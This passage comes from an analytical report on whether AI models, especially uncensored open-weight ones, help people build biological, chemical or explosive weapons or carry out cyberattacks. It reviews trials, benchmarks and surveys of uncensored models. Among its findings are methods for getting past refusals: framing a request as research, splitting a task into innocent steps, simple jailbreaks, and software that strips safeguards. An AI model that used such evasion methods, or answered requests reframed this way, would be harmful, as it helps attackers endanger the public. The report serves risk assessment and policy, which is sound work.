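Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the AI testing company Scale AI, studied 57 novices using models of the same generation and found a much larger effect. None of the work took place in a laboratory. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically completed one longer task on a computer, either with models or without. The eight sets of tasks included the virology and human pathogen tests that companies use on their models. People had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

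The novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without on the virology test, and 41.3% and 10.4% on the human pathogen test. Overall, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

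On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. On one of these, the virology test, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time. The results don't show that a novice with a model can replace a virologist.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. In molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. The novices evidently rejected good answers or failed to ask for them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. An exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many subjects, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of the questions online, which may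 have helped them.

Models did not improve scores on one set of tasks, for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper for a virology design problem. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a statistically insignificant difference. A model may add little once someone has the right source and only needs to understand it. This result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

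Of the participants who used models, 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations, but this goes further than their evidence, which shows only that few participants reported difficulty. Some of the tests deliberately left out openly hazardous questions, so the models may have had little reason to refuse. Some participants also had experience of testing language models. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, on questions like these, an uncensored model would have given the novices little that the hosted models did not.

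### From a right answer to a finished task

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. A correct answer completes a written test question, but someone in the lab still has to try it. Test questions also come with the relevant details already selected and described in an expert's words. A beginner whose cells are dying must notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter, and describe them well enough for the model to help. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason test scores may overstate how useful a model is to a novice.

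The studies also differed in how much room they left for improvement. On Zhang and colleagues' tests, people without models got about 5% right, so their score could have risen many times over. In cell culture, 55% of people succeeded with the internet alone, so even a model that made everybody succeed would have multiplied the rate by only 1.8.

An example with invented numbers shows how a large gain in knowledge can become a small gain in finished work. Suppose a project has a knowledge step, in which a person must find a workable plan, and a laboratory step, in which the person carries it out. With the internet alone, the chance of passing the knowledge step is 0.2. With a model it is 0.8. The chance of passing the laboratory step is 0.05 either way. The chance of completing the project is then

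0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 without the model, and

0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 with it.

The model has quadrupled the success rate, but 96 of every 100 people still fail. If 1,000 people tried, 40 would succeed instead of 10. Whether 30 extra successes are tolerable depends on what people were trying to make.

Multiplying the two numbers assumes that people who pass the knowledge step have the same 5% chance in the laboratory whether or not they needed a model. That may be wrong, because the 200 people in 1,000 who can find a plan unaided are probably more able than the 600 who need a model. If those 600 have only a 2% chance in the laboratory, they add 12 successes to the original 10, and the overall rate rises to 0.022 instead of 0.04.

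The model might also help in the laboratory. If it raised the chance of success there from 0.05 to 0.07, a 1.4-fold gain like the one Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056. Modest help at a very difficult step can therefore matter, particularly when combined with better knowledge.

If the internet alone instead gives a 0.8 chance of passing the knowledge step, the project succeeds 4% of the time with or without the model, so refusals don't reduce the risk. Even a perfect model would raise the rate only to 5%. People who say the information is online anyway are in effect claiming that this starting chance is 0.8, but it surely differs by task. It seems fairly high for growing cells, where most people managed without a model, and low for the specialist questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

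### How hard laboratory skill is to learn

The 0.05 in the example stands for tacit knowledge, and some researchers think it should be much higher. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), a paper by SecureBio scientists, argues that the term combines skills that differ greatly in difficulty. It estimates that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably and to spot common failures such as contamination takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to diagnose a kind of failure nobody has written about, can take years.

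Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. They note that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including teenagers, enter a yearly competition to engineer living things. Many people can therefore learn laboratory work, but most of these students had teachers and somebody to ask when an experiment failed, unlike a person working secretly with a local model.

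The laboratory trial better shows what people can learn without a teacher. More than half of those with only the internet learned to keep human cells alive, though the researchers had expected the lack of a mentor to be a bigger obstacle. This supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. But at most 18% of either group succeeded at DNA assembly or virus production, and few people completed all three core tasks. Practical difficulty is a barrier to longer projects, at least within eight weeks.

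Brent and McKelvey's claim that models can put much of this skill into words therefore looks partly right. Models probably sped up cell culture, one of the most hands-on tasks in the trial. They helped less where their advice was wrong, and advice can improve faster than a beginner's manual skill. The results are also consistent with Glazzard and colleagues' expectation that making a weapon will still take a great deal of skill, since even with a fully equipped laboratory and a harmless virus, about 19 in 20 people failed to complete the core tasks.

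### Newer trials, and people with training

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with current models. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' second survey expected that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many people had failed because of wrong plans, and the forecasts now look rather low. If a repeat found a fivefold gain, the forecasters said, their median estimate of the chance of a disastrous outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

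In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a large trial of attack planning. Most participants had taken a relevant course but had no degree in the subject. Some wrote an attack plan with a model from the start. Others used only the internet, and some of them returned on a second day to improve their plans with a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved a model. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a meaningful gain only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. The biology result resembles RAND's from two years earlier. The trial, like RAND's, measured plans on paper, and Amazon was evaluating models before release, so it provides limited evidence about the strongest models available now.

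People with training may benefit more than beginners, because they can recognise a bad answer and already know how to handle the equipment. Anthropic has tested this with biologists with doctorates, again on paper. In a 2025 trial, those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high on a task about reconstructing a virus as those with only the internet. Anthropic ran two further trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of the company's report, virology protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol, and no plan in the other trial was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

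The fall to 4.3 is an improvement, but a single critical failure can ruin a project. The scores did not improve steadily from one model to the next, which suggests differences between participants matter a good deal in trials of this size. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of trained scientists using models in the lab. This is a serious gap because a person with some training is a more likely attacker than a complete beginner.

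In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. This is an assessment of what the model could do, not a success rate measured in a laboratory, but it suggests that results from mid-2025 are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

New models come out faster than laboratory trials can test them. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. The co-author who wrote the METR essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial then shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can strengthen the safeguards. The co-author acknowledges that this plan fails for releases that nobody can reverse.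 If a trial of an open-weight model finishes six months after release, people will already have downloaded the model, whatever danger the trial finds.

No published trial seems to have tested an uncensored local model. The closest are Anthropic's trial of Claude with its safeguards removed, the Active Site trial with classifiers off, and Reflection's small trial of the open-weight models Beam and Kimi K3. To measure what an uncensored model adds, researchers would need to compare three groups doing the same work: one with only the internet, one with an ordinary hosted model, and one with an uncensored model on a home computer. The work would have to involve questions that hosted models refuse, or the safeguards wouldn't affect the result. Researchers can't safely let beginners practise most such work in a laboratory, so studies will have to rely at least partly on harmless substitutes and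 written plans.

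## Explosives, chemicals and cyberattacks

Most trials of AI and weapons concern biology, and their results don't apply directly to bombs, poisons or hacking. These threats differ in the materials and skills required, the number of people at risk and how long an attacker takes to discover a mistake. Hacking differs most from biology because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself.

### How the hazards differ

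A bomb or a poison mostly harms people nearby, unlike a contagious disease, which can spread far. The 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, far fewer than the thousands of casualties that OpenAI's framework counts as "severe harm". A company could therefore follow the framework and still do little testing on explosives. Tech Against Terrorism makes a similar complaint about governments in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), saying that their reviews of new models focus on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary.

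Terrorists have had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that failed with anthrax, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But it had trained chemists and a lot of money, which a lone person with a home computer usually lacks.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons and explosives | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
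| Materials | A living agent and a laboratory | Chemicals, some of them restricted | A computer and a connection |
| Practical difficulty | Weeks of delicate laboratory work | Making and handling dangerous substances | Getting in and staying unnoticed |
| Discovering a mistake | Days or weeks | Sometimes through an injury | Often seconds |
| Possible reach | Far beyond the point of release, if contagious | Mostly people nearby | Many computers at once |
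| Who does the work | A person | A person | A person or the model |

Uncensored local models make many mistakes, but these protect the public much less from hackers than from amateur chemists, because hackers find out about them sooner. If a model writes a faulty hacking program, the program fails within seconds and the error message helps the model correct it. A beginner who follows a faulty chemical procedure may be hurt before learning that it was wrong.

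### Terrorist questions put to 27 models

Tech Against Terrorism published the first results of its benchmark in July 2026. Its testers collected almost 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four hosted. They asked each question once, in English, with no jailbreak and no follow-up. Some versions of a question stated a wish to cause harm, some gave no purpose, and some claimed to come from a researcher.

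The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they refused at first but then supplied the content. The testers judged that around a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search.

Two of the 27 were uncensored copies that third parties had made from open-weight models. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. They account for only a small part of the poor overall result. If every model received the same number of prompts, these two produced 2 in 27 of the responses, or 7.4%. Even if all of those were usable, the other 25 models must have given usable help in about 28% of theirs:

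(33.3 − 7.4) ÷ 92.6 = 0.28.

Lying to ordinary models also worked fairly well. Their average compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented the same request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose. Switching to an uncensored model could more than double compliance again. Because these figures are averages, a would-be bomber who tried several ordinary models could probably get a higher rate than 42% without altering any of them.

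Tech Against Terrorism counts the jump from 17% to 42% as a weakness because the technical content of the request had not changed. A genuine researcher might welcome the extra help, and OpenSafeIntent, a test that compares benign and malicious versions of the same task, treats full help as the right response to the benign version. The jump is a fault only if an anonymous researcher should not get the information at all, which is surely the case for instructions on building a bomb.

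Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, edged weapons or getting firearms. Removing refusals should therefore make the most difference for explosives. An uncensored model that answers nearly everything would answer almost five times as many explosives questions as a typical model, but only about one and a half times as many about improvised chemical weapons, because typical models already answer most of those.

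Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind, so hosting did not separate the safest models from the rest. The two uncensored copies and two models from the French developer Mistral ranked lowest. Stripping the safeguards from Falcon3 would remove much more protection than stripping them from the Mistral models, which have rather little.

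### The comparison with a web search

The testers used an automated search agent to test the objection that such information is already online. For each prompt, the agent ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time. The testers then graded how much the model's answer added. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models added to the public information at least once. Nine gave accurate content that someone could act on, including procedures for making explosives.

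This is better evidence than a refusal rate because it takes account of what people could learn anyway. But "at least once" is a low bar. Suppose a model had only a 2% chance of exceeding the search results on any one prompt, and that 40 prompts covered these topics. The chance of at least one such answer would be

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.55,

and 15 of 27 is 56%. Rare lapses could therefore produce the whole result. An attacker can of course keep asking until a lapse occurs, so rare lapses still matter, though the attacker would also have to recognise the good answer among the others.

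The result also depends on how well the agent searched. Models learn mostly from published text, so when a model's answer is better than what the search found, the model has usually gathered scattered material or explained it more clearly, which can be a real help. But if the agent stopped early or missed a specialist source, the comparison would credit the model with information that a patient person could have found.

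Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative floor because real users ask follow-up questions and the pilot covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. That is a fair description of how readily the models answer. But the danger isn't necessarily higher than the figures suggest, because the testers graded text and nobody tried to carry out the instructions.

Hadley directs the organisation, runs the benchmark and has been the main interpreter of its results. The organisation paid for the work itself and now offers to help AI developers add its list of misuses to their testing. An independent group should repeat the grading, particularly the judgement of what counts as "usable", though none of this makes the numbers wrong.

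### Few trials with people

Trials with people could show whether such answers make attacks easier, but hardly any cover chemicals. Gupta and colleagues compared the human studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that most dealt only with biology. A 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts was an exception, mixing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. It used both the ordinary Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful, which is close to an uncensored model. Anthropic found no significant uplift, but with three groups of about ten people, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and Claude 3 is now far out of date. Gupta and colleagues' own trial of attack plans did not confirm a meaningful gain for chemical weapons either.

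Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of whether AI helps people make explosives. People have long made bombs without it. The Norwegian ultranationalist whom Brent and McKelvey studied did the chemistry for his in 2011, years before ChatGPT. If a determined person already has a fair chance of success with the internet alone, a model can't improve that chance as much. It might still help less determined people who would otherwise give up, and there are probably more of them. The known plots involving AI can't show how much it helps, since nobody knows what those attackers would have managed without it.

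### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The evidence on hacking is much better, because researchers can safely let a model attack a simulated network. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure in that range comes from 70 short tasks the institute used, such as finding a flaw in a program. They range from tasks that need only a technical background to ones that usually need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, matched the best hosted models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long series of steps by itself. GLM-5.2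 got only as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than the first used tasks.

Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months uses its own index of cyber ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model on that index. The two estimates overlap and use different tests and models, so they don't show that the lag has grown. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three new, better-defended networks, it matched a hosted model from June, but neither model completed the institute's hardest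 network.

The significance of a lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured this by how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lag means hosted models can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long (2^(4 ÷ 5.7)), and a seven-month lag means about 2.3 times as long. This gives defenders with access to the best hosted models a useful but modest advantage.

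These lags apply to large models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with data-centre chips, which few people have at home. Models that fit on a gaming computer will be further behind, as in biology.

### Kimi K3 against a simulated company

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers two tests. In the first, models received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and had to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best hosted models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

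The second test simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Two hosted models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

By a standard exact method, one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be useful to an attacker who can afford to keep trying. If the true rate were 10%, 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). UK AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 20 runs would cost less than $1,000.

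Real networks are harder to attack repeatedly than the simulation, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the goal that its designers had built in. The model also started inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. This is still a serious ability, because many small companies have weak defences and nobody watching for intruders at night.

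This comparison favored the hosted models because the testers switched off the companies' filters for them. An ordinary customer would get less help from these models than the scores suggest. The testers did not do this for Kimi K3, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### Refusals that were already weak

An uncensored version of Kimi K3 would therefore add little in these tests. The same is true of GLM-5.2, though its refusals are stronger for some requests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that had it build a working attack step by step. Removing its refusals would help only users who state a malicious purpose.

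GLM-5.3 is more capable and appears no better protected. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and benefits from the contrast. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

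Security testers and intruders ask for the same work, so a company hosting an AI model protects people mostly by noticing when a customer is attacking someone else's network and closing the account. When hackers run a model privately instead, losing this monitoring removes more protection than losing the model's refusals.

### Hacking trials with people

The largest trial of whether AI helps people hack used models from 2025. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three chains of hacking challenges and let only half of them use leading hosted models. UK AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026.

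Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher among novices with AI than among novices without it. The difference among people with technical skills was 5 points. Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain, so the models seem to have helped them get started and perhaps kept them from giving up. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial in biology showed a similar pattern.

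Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or a fifth of everyone with AI, needed at least three more messages to get past one. These are some of the few direct data on how much refusals slow down a person trying to attack a system. An uncensored model of equal ability would have saved these people time, but it would probably not have changed many results, since most participants failed the harder challenges even with AI.

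*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a slightly clearer benefit. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attacks. Those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average than those with only the internet (0.88 steps, with a 95% range of 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, comparing results task by task, also found a benefit, but it was not statistically significant. The weakest participants gained most. Che and colleagues also tested ten models and found that they rarely refused when someone broke a harmful job into small, innocent-looking steps, which is another reason to expect that removing refusals would give attackers little extra help here.

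RAND's researchers then repeated their challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands on a computer, in place of the novices (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Using Claude models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the person supervising did little except deal with frozen programs.

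Almost everyone in the first trial had failed these tasks, with up to eight hours and a chatbot to consult. Now people only had to install a program and wait. The first trial's finding of little uplift was correct for chatbots from mid-2025 but out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. GLM-5.2 matched one of those Claude models, Opus 4.6, on UK AISI's short tasks, so an open-weight model could probably have done much the same by June.

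In a laboratory, the user's manual skill limits how much a model can help. When the model does the hacking itself, a novice and a technician get almost the same result, so a trial that compares their skills reveals little about uplift. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a competition whose results are consistent with this. About 73% of 120 teams using AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the teams themselves.

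Nobody defended the targets in RAND's studies. Sperisen and colleagues expect that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon, but they want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

### The race to install updates

Cyber defenders can patch flaws, but a patch can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the correction.

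*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned published corrections for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of Firefox users at over 200 million. Specialists could already build such attacks, but it took rare skill. The main defence now is to shorten the time between publishing a correction and delivering it to users.

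People disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to help defend the company in July, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The critic's argument is stronger for hospitals, small firms and others that update slowly, while Delangue's is stronger for browsers and cloud services, where one company can fix the software for every user.

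*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical flaws disclosed in autumn 2026, in what people called "Black October". Lambert thinks the overworked security teams are a sign that the system is working, as more people join the effort to patch the internet. He may be right, since defenders can fix flaws once they are disclosed. But until the updates are installed, the disclosures also give anyone with a capable open-weight model a long list of targets.

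## How far uncensored models have spread and how they are used

Hugging Face offers thousands of uncensored models, and several groups of researchers have tried to count them. Finding out what people do with them is much harder. The best-documented cases of people using AI to plan violence involve hosted chatbots, but this may partly be because hosting companies keep records, while home computers don't send records to anyone.

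### Counting the models

The fullest survey is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the research company 10a Labs (2026). Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages where people post a model's files. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort these, and it rejected about 30% as false matches. The rest dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 classed 3,471 of them as original uncensored models and 8,164 as compressed copies, which need less memory to run. The remainder were mostly blends of several models.

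Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The survey also leaves out private collections and Chinese sharing sites. The number of repositories is a poor guide to the number of users, since a popular model can have dozens of repositories and some repositories may go unused.

People published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when new software automated the work, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. They used the software to make a little over half of the new models. They apparently made the rest, roughly 155 a month, in other ways. That is still far more than 89, so some of the growth would probably have happened without the software. But many makers don't say how they altered their models, so the software's true share could be larger.

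Most of these models are not very capable. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and ordinary graphics cards. Meta's Code World Model, which roughly matched human specialists on practical biology questions, has 32 billion, and a model a quarter of that size probably stores much less knowledge. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* on altered versions of some of the best Chinese open-weight models, which are larger, but few people own a computer that could run them.

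In an earlier survey, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) also searched by keyword and found 8,608 repositories. One keyword was "roleplay", so the count may include storytelling models that still refuse other requests.

Sokhansanj also tested whether a selection of altered models behaved as advertised. The test requests covered election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways to evade regulations. Unaltered models complied with 18.8% of them and altered ones with 74.1% on average. The altered models failed to comply more often than the two uncensored models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. Size made little difference to compliance, as some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion. However, smaller models usually give worse answers.

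Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a broader definition and a different method. They traced which models and training data people had used to make other models, and inferred from these links which ones lacked safeguards. They identified 11,598 models, and all 84 in a random sample they checked were uncensored by their definition. However, the definition includes base models, which developers publish before teaching them to refuse anything. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model, so its download count is weak evidence of how many people look for a model without refusals.

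| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, August 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including base models |
| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that match certain keywords |
| 10a Labs, to March 2026 | 12,360 | Altered models, copies, blends and some harmful datasets |
| WYSU, May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024 |
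| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with tags that indicate missing safeguards |

These totals differ mostly because the sources counted different things, so comparing them doesn't measure growth. The rise from 600 to over 6,000 is a better guide to growth because it follows one technique over time.

Download counts don't show the number of users either. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. Someone who runs a model on a new rented server each day may download it every time, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. More than half of the repositories in that survey use a file format designed for home computers, but people downloaded the uncompressed models most. Some of those downloads may come from developers who want to work on the full version.

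### Why removing a model does little

After someone publishes an uncensored model, other people download it, compress it to suit various computers, and post the results under their own accounts. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original (8,164 ÷ 3,471). If Hugging Face deletes the original, these copies stay up and people can copy them again. Models also spread to other sites, where Hugging Face can't delete them. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they identified on at least one of five other platforms.

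The number of copies per original varied widely. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Deleting models could probably remove many obscure ones from public view, but it would not work for the popular ones, which matter most.

Copying is more concentrated than production. At least 1,055 accounts made original uncensored models, most of them only one each, while three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. 10a Labs therefore argues that action against a few copiers would affect far more of the supply than action against producers. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had posted there. 10a Labs says that copies of that account's work persist elsewhere, but doesn't report how many of those models became harder to find, which would be the best test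 of whether removal works. Any effect might not last, because the largest copiers have automated much of the job and others could do the same.

Even if every uncensored copy were deleted, people could make new ones from the unaltered models, which remain freely available. Weidmann, the developer of software that removes refusals, is working to keep that software available if sites take altered models down (WYSU).

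Hugging Face does remove some models. In October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found the same creator offering other altered models and several other creators advertising theirs for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the rest. Its rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model altered only to stop refusing requests was not necessarily designed for either.

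Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. He is right that convenience matters, because a teenager with a passing interest in violence may give up if the first search finds nothing, even though a patient criminal would keep looking.

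### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. Programmers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the automated software came out, while uncensored models were becoming much easier to install, so a shortage of models had apparently not been holding programmers back.

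The survey classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This broad category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of legal pornography. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. The other 75% of applications could serve honest or harmful purposes.

The 25% is also a share of programs, which may be very different from the share of use. GitHub users can star a project, much like bookmarking it, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Many probably have hardly any users besides their creators.

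Some people use uncensored models that run on someone else's computer. 10a Labs found 110 applications that connect to the messaging service Telegram and let people chat with such models there. It also describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it. Customers of these services avoid refusals, but the services may still keep a log of their use.

The evidence of criminal use is strongest for hacking and illegal sexual content. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites and 229 GitHub projects that ran on models without safeguards. They also found 32 listings on three underground forums, mainly about sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced forum members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell to one another. Some services offered sexual role-play involving children, a serious harm that companies do not track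 as a preparedness topic.

On one cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended software that removes safeguards (WYSU).

Neither study provides much evidence about weapons. Lin and colleagues limited their analysis to sexual role-play, sexual storytelling, hacking and malicious code. Somebody who wants to ask about explosives can use an ordinary chat program instead of a specialised application.

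### Good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse

Security research is probably the strongest legitimate use, since a refusal halfway through a test wastes the tester's time. Honest testers surely use some of the 257 cybersecurity tools in the 10a Labs survey. Researchers who study refusals also need models that don't refuse for comparison, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

Moderators building a filter to catch threats or terrorist propaganda also need many examples of both, and a model that refuses to write or label such material is little help. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards can help people catch bad actors. Police trainers may want a model to play a realistic plotter, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre in Nebraska, mentioned simulated attacks as a possible use.

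AI models sometimes refuse to help novelists write about murder, abuse or sex. Most hosted models will help with a crime novel, but a writer may not want a company to decide how dark a scene can be. Sexual stories and role-play account for at least 92 of the applications in the 10a Labs survey, and much of that is presumably legal entertainment for adults.

Some people have medical questions they would rather not send to a company. Someone who takes illegal drugs may need to know which combinations are dangerous, and a person in a violent relationship may not want a record of asking about injuries. A local model keeps these questions private, and an uncensored one won't refuse to answer them. But its answers may be wrong, and an unaltered local model would answer most medical questions just as well.

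No survey has asked a representative sample of users what they do with uncensored models, so nobody knows how common each of these uses is. Weidmann says removing refusals just "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about altered models. That seems reasonable, since the evidence shows many plausible honest uses and some criminal ones.

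### Plots and attacks that involved AI

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had counted over 30 publicly known cases in which terrorists, other violent extremists or people planning mass violence got practical help from AI. The organisation links these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers might have done the same without AI, so the link doesn't mean that AI caused the deaths.

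It is not publicly known how many of these cases involved hosted models and how many involved local ones. Tech Against Terrorism's announcement gives no breakdown, and a tool's name would not always show which kind was used, because people can use a model such as DeepSeek's through an app or run it on their own computers.

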